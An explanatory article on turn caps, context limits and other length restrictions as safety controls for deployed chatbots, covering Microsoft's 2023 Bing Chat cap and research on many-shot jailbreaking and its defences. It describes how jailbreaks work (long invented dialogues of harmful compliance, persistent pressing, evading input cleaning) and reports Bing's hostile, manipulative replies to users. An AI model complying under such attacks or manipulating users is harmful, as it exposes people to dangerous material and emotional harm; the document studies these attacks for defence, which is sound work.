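# Limiting interaction length as a safety control for deployed language models

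## What a length limit restricts, and how length can raise risk

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people exchange messages with such a model. Their developers also train it to be helpful and to refuse some requests, mostly using short exchanges. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user press three models for harmful material. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the greatest length they tried.

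When a chatbot misbehaves, the company that offers it (the deployer) can change the model, or leave the model as it is and limit how long people interact with it. Microsoft limited Bing Chat this way in 2023, and some services for schools have similar limits today. According to MagicSchool's *Student Safety Updates*, a student's chat closes after about 50 messages. Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* describes a daily limit on use of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. A deployer can introduce such limits quickly, without knowing why the model misbehaves. Whether they reduce harm depends on what they restrict and why length was a problem.

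### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is one conversation, which begins with an empty history and ends when the user starts a new one.

The model retains nothing between turns. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless", so the software around the model has to store the conversation and resend it with each new message. At turn 40 the model therefore processes the 39 earlier exchanges, including its own replies, and then the new message. All the text it receives is its context, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, uploaded documents and search results. The context window is the largest amount of context a model can take in, measured in tokens (word pieces). *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gives the original ChatGPT's window as 4,096 tokens,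 or about 3,000 words. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens for the newest models.

Earlier messages give a language model patterns as well as facts. The model tends to continue those patterns with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed during training), which researchers call in-context learning. This is usually helpful, since a user who asks once for short answers in French doesn't have to ask again. But models can also continue bad patterns. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that reasoning errors, invented facts and quirks of style from a model's earlier replies reappeared in later ones. Similarly, a model that has already softened a refusal twice may soften it further.

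None of this changes the model's weights, so it disappears when the context is cleared. A reset, which starts a new session with an empty context, returns the model to its state at turn one. In products with a memory feature, however, a new session does not start empty, because personal details carry over from earlier conversations.

### Four kinds of limit

A turn cap limits the number of turns in a session, after which the user must start a new session. It does not limit how much text a turn contains, so a user can paste a whole book into the first turn. It also does not limit how many sessions follow; students using MagicSchool, for example, can open a new chat immediately.

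A limit on context restricts how much text the model receives. It usually does not end the conversation, because the software can drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones or replace them with a summary (compaction). With automatic summarising on, most conversations can go on indefinitely, as Anthropic explains in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The model then works from a partial history of a conversation that may have lasted six hours.

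Turns and tokens are different quantities, and *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why a deployer might care about both. The researchers asked models for their position on a question, filled the context in one of several ways, and asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's shifted on 27.2% of political questions after it read long texts on politics, without any debate. A turn cap would not have prevented the second result, because the texts fit into a single message. A tight token limit might have prevented it but still allowed ten short rounds of debate.

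Limits on sessions or messages per day restrict total use but let the user decide how to spread it out. Khan Academy says it sets its limit because extended sessions can become repetitive or drift away from educational purposes. A daily limit addresses this problem only indirectly, since a student could use the whole allowance in one sitting.

A time limit caps the length of a conversation in minutes, regardless of its content or number of turns. It also doesn't necessarily clear the context. If the user can reopen the conversation the next day, the model receives the same history as before, so the overnight break affects only the user.

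Most limits that users encounter have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* separates usage limits, which cover all of a person's chats over five hours or a week, from length limits, which come from the context window and apply to one chat. An older help page, *About Claude Pro usage*, attributed the usage limits to the computing power that the model needs, especially for large attachments and long conversations. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes one unit at turn one, two at turn two and so on, for a total of 20,100 units over a 200-turn session. Splitting those 200 turns into forty sessions of five reduces the total to 600. Storing the processed history between turns reduces the computation but does not shorten the context.

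Short sessions reliably save money, whether or not they improve safety. A deployer who sets a limit to save money has no reason to set it at the point where replies get worse, and has a strong incentive to sell a way past it. Anthropic lets paying users buy credits to continue, which makes sense if the limit is meant to control costs. Selling extensions would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to prevent harm.

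### Three ways in which length can matter

Long conversations can be risky because the accumulated context changes the model's behaviour. Geng and colleagues found this kind of effect, and Salmani and Lewis probably did too. If context is the cause, a reset should help because it removes that context. But when Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds of persuasion, the models' stated views changed early, while their choices of action in tasks with tools kept changing as the conversation grew. A cap at ten rounds would have come too late to prevent most of the change in stated views.

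Longer conversations can be riskier simply because more turns give more chances of a bad reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by repeatedly putting 313 harmful requests to five models, always from the same starting point and without trying to get round refusals. When limited to its single most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The conversations never got longer, so a cap on turns would have made no difference and only a limit on the total number of attempts would have helped.

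Length can also mean how long a person has been using an AI, across many conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and compares them with 1,506 others who had one conversation. The researchers had adjusted some versions of the AI to be warmer and more personal than usual. Participants' sadness at the end of their conversations rose by about two percentage points a week, with most of the increase in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. Each conversation lasted only five to ten minutes, so a cap on session length would have done little to prevent any effects of the repeated contact.

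Limits on daily time look better suited to that problem, but the evidence for them is weaker than it first appears. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found that people who spent more time per day with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and seeing less of other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to types of topic, but not to an amount of daily use. They adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but heavy use could still be a sign of a bad month rather than its cause. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

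### The arithmetic of a turn cap

The first two of these effects, on the model's behaviour and on the number of chances, fit into one formula. Let $h_t$ be the per-turn risk: the chance that the reply at turn $t$ is harmful, given that no earlier reply was. The chance of getting through a turn safely is $1 - h_t$, and the chance of getting through all $n$ turns is the product of these. Hence

$$P(\text{at least one harmful reply in } n \text{ turns}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t).$$

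The formula comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until some event, such as a relapse. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied it to chatbots in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They asked nine models questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and challenged that answer up to eight times. The event they measured was the first wrong answer, not the first harmful one, but the same method can be used for harmful answers. The risk varied from turn to turn and jumped when a user's message differed sharply in content from the one before, so the turn number is at best a rough stand-in for what is happening in the conversation.

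Suppose someone will have 200 turns with a chatbot, and starting a new session returns the per-turn risk to its value at turn one. The deployer can allow all 200 turns in one session or set a cap that splits them into shorter sessions. The per-turn risks in this table are invented for illustration; no one has measured them in a real product.

| Per-turn risk (illustrative) | One session of 200 turns | Four sessions of 50 | 40 sessions of five |
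|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Rising: 0.01% times the turn number | 87% | 40% | 6% |
| Falling: 0.5% divided by the turn number | 3% | 9% | 37% |

If the risk per turn is constant, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.999^{200}$ however the deployer divides the turns. The cap doesn't reduce that risk, and it interrupts the user 39 times.

When risk rises over a session, the cap greatly reduces it. In the single session, the risk reaches 2% at the last turn, and the 200 per-turn risks add up to 2.01. Under the cap of five, no turn carries more than 0.05%, and the total is 0.06. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making models safer over many turns, explains that this sum gives a quick upper limit on the chance of at least one harmful reply. The limit is close to the true chance when the total is small and useless when it exceeds one. No cap can remove all the risk.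 Even if every session lasted a single turn, 200 turns at 0.01% each would leave about a 2% chance of a harmful reply. To get below that, the deployer has to change the model, filter its replies or reduce the total number of turns.

A study by Nicholls and colleagues found something like the falling case, in which a model is most dangerous when it has no history with the user. The study gave five models the same long conversation with a user who was losing touch with reality. As more of that history went into the context, GPT-4o's replies became riskier, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 intervened more firmly. A hundred such turns are much stronger evidence that a person is unwell than one odd remark. A cap would make the user start over with a model that has none of that evidence.

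The table is based on a fixed total of 200 turns, but in practice some people will stop when a session closes. This lowers the risk in every row, but those people also lose whatever good the remaining turns would have done. The table is also based on steady change from the first turn onward. If risk stays low for 60 turns and then climbs, a cap at 50 provides nearly all the benefit, and a cap at five mostly adds annoyance. If risk climbs over the first five turns and then levels off, a cap at 50 provides almost no benefit.

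### What to ask of each case

To find out whether per-turn risk rises with length, it is better to give the same model the same request early and late in a conversation, with everything else held constant, than to rely on logs of ordinary use. In those logs, the users still talking at turn 150 differ from those who left at turn three, and they are probably asking for different things.

If users can simply restart, someone trying to extract harmful material can get around a length limit within seconds by opening a new session and pasting in the old text. The interruption itself might help someone who has slid into a strange conversation without meaning to, unless the product's memory brings the old conversation back.

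Most people would never notice a generous cap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that the median real conversation had two exchanges in WildChat, an older collection, and three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in ShareChat, a newer one. The means are higher, 11.2 in Gemini's case, which suggests that a small number of conversations are very long. A cap restricts those conversations, whether the user is becoming delusional or spending a week on a piece of software. Huang and colleagues found that many messages in the middle of a conversation make sense without what came before, but that deleting the whole history, as a reset does, made replies substantially worse.

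## Microsoft's turn cap on Bing Chat, 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release publicly until March (Microsoft, *The new Bing*, 2023). Chats had no length limit at first. Within two weeks Microsoft had admitted more than a million people to the preview (Microsoft, *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*).

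Some users soon received hostile replies. Fortune (2023) reported on 14 February that Bing had told a user to apologise, stop arguing, end the conversation and "start a new one with a better attitude." Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes another exchange, in which Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the user's phone must be faulty. Bing also compared a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*.

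The most famous conversation took place on the evening of 14 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that it lasted about two hours and came to about 10,000 words. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married. The conversation's content mattered as well as its length. The replies turned strange, according to Fortune (2023), when Roose asked whether Bing had a "shadow self" (the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a person), a question that a user could ask in the first turn.

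In a blog post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. It offered two explanations. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes matched the tone of the user's messages, although Microsoft said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't run into it. Both explanations are plausible, given how readily models continue patterns in their context, but Microsoft published no test of either.

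Two days later, on 17 February, Microsoft introduced the cap in a second post also titled *The new Bing & Edge*. Users could have five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing did not reply until they clicked a broom icon, which cleared the context (gHacks, *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*). This time Microsoft gave only the first explanation, that long sessions confuse the model. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

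The five-turn cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble appeared, which left a wide safety margin. The much looser daily limit allowed ten full sessions, enough for someone to spend an evening with the chatbot if they kept starting new ones.

### How Microsoft loosened the cap

The first version of the cap lasted four days. In a third post, *The new Bing and Edge*, on 21 February, Microsoft said it had imposed the cap in response to "a handful of cases" involving long chats, which its internal testing would not typically have found. After many users asked for longer chats back, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and said it intended to raise them further.

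Microsoft raised the cap quickly. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) covers the increase of 24 February, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) covers that of 8 March. Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, and Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, report the later increases.

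| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8, with a brief slip back to 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also made the cap less inconvenient. Its release notes from around the start of March describe a turn counter with stoplights under each reply, so that people could see a reset coming. From 24 February, ordinary searches no longer counted towards the daily limit. The same notes describe a new choice of three tones: Precise for shorter answers focused on search, Creative for longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced in between.

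By September 2023 the cap's purpose had largely changed. When users asked for 40 or 50 turns to work on research papers, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, replied that "nobody hits 30". He called the limit mostly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). His claim that nobody hits 30 is weak evidence that nobody wanted more turns, because people who know about a limit can plan around it or take long tasks to another chatbot.

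Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in Bing in November 2023, and the daily limit disappeared soon afterwards. CentrumXP (2024) reported that Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed in January 2024 that the free version no longer had a daily limit, though the company still watched for automated copying. A month later, Microsoft (2024) still listed the turn cap as a safeguard against "conversational drift", its name for long chats that become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. In April 2024, Microsoft removed the limits on chats per day and turns per conversation for business customers paying for Copilot for Microsoft 365, and gave them priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

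Microsoft's current description of the consumer version of Copilot, dated 10 November 2026, no longer lists a turn cap among its safeguards (Microsoft, 2026). It lists filters, standing instructions and crisis resources for users at risk of suicide. It also says that Copilot may remind users to take a break after a long period of continuous conversation. Users can ignore the reminder and keep going.

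Other limits remain, though they seem to serve different purposes. In August 2026, a user posting as FrancoDT (2026) reported in *New CO-Pilot behavior starting today* a strict daily limit for free users, with a prompt to upgrade for a higher one. This limit looks like a way to control costs or sell subscriptions.

### Whether the cap reduced bad replies

The cap made a two-hour session like Roose's impossible. It took effect three days after that conversation and didn't require retraining the model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours, in part by limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had curbed Bing's emotional language mostly through these limits.

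It is hard to know how much the cap helped, because Microsoft changed several other things at around the same time. On the day it introduced the cap, Microsoft also seems to have stopped Bing from discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. That restriction alone might have blocked Roose's question about a shadow self, even on the first turn. Windows Latest (2023) found in its tests that Microsoft had also turned off several features, including the creation of questionnaires.

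In late February, while the cap was still tight, Microsoft introduced a new tagging system and a new set of standing instructions, which altered the chatbot's tone and relaxed some constraints. The release notes from early March also describe changes to behaviour that had made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial". Sessions were limited to six turns at the time, so some hostile replies may have occurred despite the cap. Six turns is also enough for some kinds of misuse, since safety can decline within the first few turns when a user keeps pressing a harmful request.

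By April, Microsoft had a system in which one model played a user in simulated conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations for harmful content, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched human labels. Microsoft could have used this system to measure the cap's effect by comparing the rates of bad replies in five-turn and 30-turn sessions with the same version of Bing. It published no such comparison, and no rate of bad replies before and after the cap.

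The later increases provide some indirect evidence about whether length alone caused the bad replies. On 14 March, less than four weeks after introducing the cap, Microsoft again allowed 15 turns, the length at which it had first noticed trouble. By June it allowed 30. If length alone had caused the bad replies, and nothing else had changed, they should have returned. Microsoft evidently believed that they would not. Parakhin said the new instructions were necessary before allowing more turns, and Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, attributed the increase of 8 March to "steady progress with quality of experience".

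The cap most likely worked as a stopgap. It prevented the longest and most publicised conversations for a few weeks, while engineers made the changes that let them relax it. The case is much weaker evidence that a cap is a good permanent control, because Microsoft didn't keep it at a restrictive level for long.

### Why the 1% figure understates the cost

Microsoft's figure of about 1% understates how many conversations the cap would have interrupted, because it counts only chats with at least 50 messages, and the cap ended chats at five turns. A few hours before the cap, Microsoft told Prakash (2023), for *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft didn't say whether "messages" included Bing's replies, but 15 messages is more than five turns either way, so the cap would have interrupted at least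 a tenth of conversations.

A small share of chats can also make up a much larger share of use. If 99 chats average three turns each and one chat has 25 turns (50 messages, counting both sides), the long chat is 1% of the total but contains about 8% of the turns. The share of people affected could be larger than 1% too. If each chat had an independent 1% chance of becoming that long, about 18% of people would have at least one such chat among 20 chats. But the long chats probably belonged to a smaller group of heavy users, who would have reached the cap repeatedly.

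Neither calculation measures how much people valued these chats. A cap doesn't affect someone who only has a quick factual question. But a user still typing at turn 25 usually has a reason to be there, and may have spent the earlier turns explaining a problem or correcting a draft, work that is lost when the chat resets. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), the low cap had made the chatbot useless for technical tasks such as coding and formatting text.

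Microsoft wanted to stop some of the long chats. It had noticed people using Bing for "social entertainment", and many early testers were trying to provoke the chatbot. The cap cut off these users, but it also cut off programmers who were halfway through fixing a bug.

Users objected at once. Endicott reported a backlash on social media in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Latest called Bing "very dumbed down", though it was also complaining about the missing features. Lesley Stahl, who interviewed Smith for CBS News, had tried the chatbot before and after the changes, and told him it had been "loads of fun" but no longer was. Smith replied that it would be fun again, and compared the restrictions to slowing down on a road while building guardrails.

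Similar complaints continued long after Microsoft relaxed the original cap. A business customer posting as Zhamatix (2024), in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, called that message "incredibly annoying" a month after Microsoft had announced unlimited conversations. Someone replied in the thread that Microsoft publishes no figure for the limit and that administrators cannot change it. The limit may be a technical one on context, unrelated to safety, but it affects users in the same way. In January 2026 another customer wrote in the thread that Copilot had cut them off during a search of six months of emails, just as they were getting close to the information they needed, and that they had to start over.

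## Many-shot jailbreaking and the size of the context window

Microsoft never showed that length by itself caused Bing's bad replies, but researchers have measured the effect of length directly for one attack, many-shot jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) put a harmful request at the end of a long invented dialogue in which an AI assistant had already answered many other harmful requests. Through in-context learning, models that refused the request on its own often answered it after enough of these examples.

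Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Five examples had no effect on it, while 256 worked consistently. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful answers was still rising as the input approached 70,000 tokens. The researchers also asked several models yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. About 128 examples were enough to make all of them, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the harmful answers.

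A turn cap doesn't prevent many-shot jailbreaking, because the whole invented dialogue reaches the model in a single turn. The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiments, by contrast, needed many real turns. The basic version of the attack requires an API, the interface through which developers send text to a model from their own software, because chat apps such as ChatGPT don't let users insert an invented history. The model itself retains nothing between turns, so it has no record to check the history against.

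A limit on context length restricts many-shot jailbreaking. Opening a new session doesn't bypass the limit, because all the examples have to be in the context at the same time.

### How the risk grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues found that the attack follows a power law, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. For $n$ examples,

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply})\right] = C\,n^{-a} + K.$$

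The left side is the negative log-probability of the harmful reply, averaged over many requests. It is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. $C$ sets the level of the curve, and a higher $C$ means a safer model. The exponent $a$ sets the slope, or how quickly extra examples raise the risk. If $K$ is above zero, the probability stays below 100% however many examples the attacker adds.

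Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero. With $C = 3$, 100 examples give a negative log-probability of $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, or a probability of $e^{-0.3}$, about 74%. If training triples $C$ to 9, the same 100 examples give $e^{-0.9}$, about 41%. But 900 examples bring the probability back to 74%, because $9/\sqrt{900}$ is again 0.3. In general, if training multiplies $C$ by $k$, the attacker needs $k^{1/a}$ times as many examples to reach the same probability.

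These probabilities are only illustrative. Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer word for word, which is tiny even when the model is very likely to comply in other words. The log-probability is useful because it shows a change in risk long before harmful answers are common enough to count.

The table below applies the same kind of invented curve to context windows of different sizes. It assumes 270 tokens per example, roughly the average for 256 examples in 70,000 tokens.

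| Context window | Examples that fit | Original model ($C=3$, $a=0.5$) | Higher level ($C=9$, $a=0.5$) | Flatter slope ($C=3$, $a=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 15 | 46% | 10% | 10% |
| 27,000 tokens | 100 | 74% | 41% | 15% |
| 243,000 tokens | 900 | 90% | 74% | 22% |
| 1 million tokens | 3,700 | 95% | 86% | 27% |

Raising the level works as well as flattening the slope in the smallest window, but it achieves very little in a window of a million tokens.

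Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, where extra examples improved the model's answers. If one mechanism produces both effects, a developer may struggle to prevent many-shot jailbreaking without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 also had steeper slopes on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples.

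### Why ordinary safety training did not solve the problem

Developers usually teach refusals through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns to produce replies that score well. Anil and colleagues plotted the likelihood of a harmful reply against the number of examples in the prompt, and tracked this curve through both kinds of training. Training made harmful replies less likely when there were no examples, but it did not reduce the curve's slope.

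The researchers then trained models against the attack itself, using invented dialogues with up to ten examples. They tested the supervised version with up to 30 examples. $C$ rose again, and the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 had the same result, and $K$ did not change noticeably either.

The researchers thought this sort of training might be enough for a product with a bounded context. If $a$ is 0.5, multiplying $C$ by ten means the attacker needs 100 times as many examples, which may not fit in a modest window. But attackers can weaken this defense by combining methods. When Anil and colleagues added another known jailbreak, the attack succeeded with a shorter input.

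### What a smaller window would cost

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, calls limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. A deployer wouldn't have to recognise the attack, and an attacker couldn't get around the limit by changing the wording or subject. But Anthropic preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. It also had a commercial reason to want one, since long inputs are part of what it sells.

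The limit would have to be severe to prevent the attack on weaker models. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) attacked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, within a window of 8,192 tokens. The model's replies were inappropriate 42% of the time after four examples of an assistant insulting users, and about 96% of the time after 48. The attack inputs in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the model. Many of them would have fit even in the original ChatGPT's window of 4,096 tokens.

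A limit that small would rule out contracts, long reports and most software work. It would also prevent people from teaching a model a new task with hundreds of harmless examples.

A looser limit might reduce a model's usefulness less than the advertised size of its window suggests. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added filler text to tasks that required models to use software tools. With 200,000 tokens of random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, although its window holds a million tokens. The score of Grok 4 Fast, which has a window of two million, fell to zero. A cap of 100,000 tokens would have taken little useful capacity from either model, but it would have left room for about 370 examples of the length in the table, more than Anil and colleagues used against Claude 2.0.

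A very small context window makes more sense for a narrow product. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries rarely needs more than a few thousand tokens, so its users lose almost nothing under a tight limit. For a general assistant, the loss of usefulness is hard to justify if other defences work.

Deployers can also shorten the context by compressing it, but this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examined methods that use an encoder, a separate program that turns text into a shorter numerical form for the model. On two standard safety tests and the researchers' own, this kind of compression substantially weakened refusals in all the models tested, though the size of the effect varied.

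### Adding a warning or a refusal to the input

Anthropic had more success with methods that classify or modify the input before the model receives it. In one test, adding text before and after the user's input to warn the model about jailbreaks cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, according to the full paper by Anil and colleagues. Putting sample refusals before the input reduced the rate only to 54%.

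The 2% figure is therefore not evidence of how well a filter would detect and block such inputs. Anil and colleagues also left open how much the warning would interfere with ordinary requests. This matters a lot because almost everyone who sends a long input has an innocent reason.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar defence in May 2026 and did measure its side effects. After the user's input, they added an exchange in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses, using the same text for every user and model. This table shows the share of harmful requests answered under many-shot attack and the change in scores on Loong and LongBench v2, two tests of work with long documents.

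| Model | No defence | With added refusal | Change on Loong | Change on LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | −0.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |

In its main results, the paper gives 32 as the number of examples behind the undefended figures, but elsewhere it gives 64 for Llama's 63.5%. With the defence, Llama's rate stayed at about 4% or below from 32 to 256 examples. The added text increased the time to answer by about a twentieth of a second.

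The defence also caused few unnecessary refusals. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. A rival method that retrained the model raised the rate to 28.0%, and Llama still answered 25.0% of the harmful requests under attack. The defence lost less than one point on long documents, which is a very small loss for a deployer whose alternative is a small context window.

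The added refusal worked much better at the end of the context than earlier. The attack's success rate on Llama was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that each harmful example pushes the model's internal activity a little further from the region associated with refusal, and that a refusal just before the reply pushes it back. They observed the drift in two small models as the number of examples rose from one to 16. Their mathematical account of the drift relies on approximations.

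Other evidence suggests that a defence at the start of a long context can become less effective. According to *Constitutional adapters* (2026), safety instructions from the developer protected a model well against four jailbreaks when the context was short. In longer contexts, the model did worse with these instructions than without them. Adjusting the model's internal activity at every token remained effective.

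Chen and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and adapted to it. The exchange is fixed and published, so a determined attacker could look for inputs that counteract it. The researchers also relied on automated judges to decide which answers were harmful.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result from training than Anil and colleagues did. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 samples of ordinary conversations, number puzzles, and attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. They also tested input cleaning, which removes the special markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's. An attacker then has to use substitute labels, so half of the attacks in the training data used them.

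Before training, the model replied appropriately to 54–79% of the longest attacks that used three sets of harmful requests, but to only 3–4% of those in the insult test. After training, it replied appropriately to 96–100% in all four tests. Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults, where at most 46% of replies were appropriate. The curve became much flatter, and in several tests its slope disappeared.

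This contradicts the earlier finding that training leaves the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the substitute labels in their training data, and suspect that cleaning worked so well partly because a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar labels. The difference in attack lengths may matter more. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, to see whether the effect of training extended to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on no more than 48.

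On one set of harmful requests, the attack still became somewhat more effective as examples were added. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that it would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times their model's context window but only about 3% of a million-token window. Training on longer attacks might raise this threshold, but they did not test that.

The trained model kept its ability to learn a new task from examples, and its scores on a standard conversation test did not change significantly. It refused fewer harmless requests than before. In long harmless conversations, however, AI judges preferred the original model's replies in 52–59% of comparisons and the trained model's in 18–23%. The trained model's replies were appropriate but less explanatory. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training data would fix this. All these conversations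 fitted within 8,192 tokens, so they provide little evidence about work with very long documents.

### Newer models, and length without harmful examples

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. Anil and colleagues used models from 2023, and the newest models Chen and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models. The low undefended rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that commercial models had become harder to attack this way. However, DeepSeek-V3's rate was still rising with length and reached 12.1% at 256 examples.

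*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on open-weight models. Dai and Patel tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 examples in the context. Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Llama-3.1-8B generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, resisted throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it against this attack. If so, a developer can make a model resistant at these lengths without shrinking the context window.

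Gemma and Llama became less likely to comply when harmless exchanges were added before a fixed number of harmful examples, even though the context was longer. A limit that drops the oldest text first would remove those harmless exchanges and keep the harmful examples. It would also keep the most recent text, which has the most influence. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Gemma's compliance rate was about 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first.

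However, length can matter apart from content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that even harmless or meaningless text could weaken refusals in Llama and Qwen models. Hadeliya and colleagues found that the direction of the effect varied between models. As filler grew to 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length they tested.

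Both changes are hard to interpret as changes in safety. GPT-4.1-nano was also failing at harmless tasks, so some of its refusals may have been malfunctions. Grok refused less, but it had also become unable to complete the harmful tasks. A deployer deciding whether a smaller window would make its product safer would have to test the model at several context lengths, with harmful, harmless and meaningless text, and measure both what it refuses and what it can still do.

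## Users who keep pressing a harmful request

Someone who gets a refusal can keep asking, without a long input or an invented history. Salmani and Lewis tested how well refusals hold up when users do this. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, which are all open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

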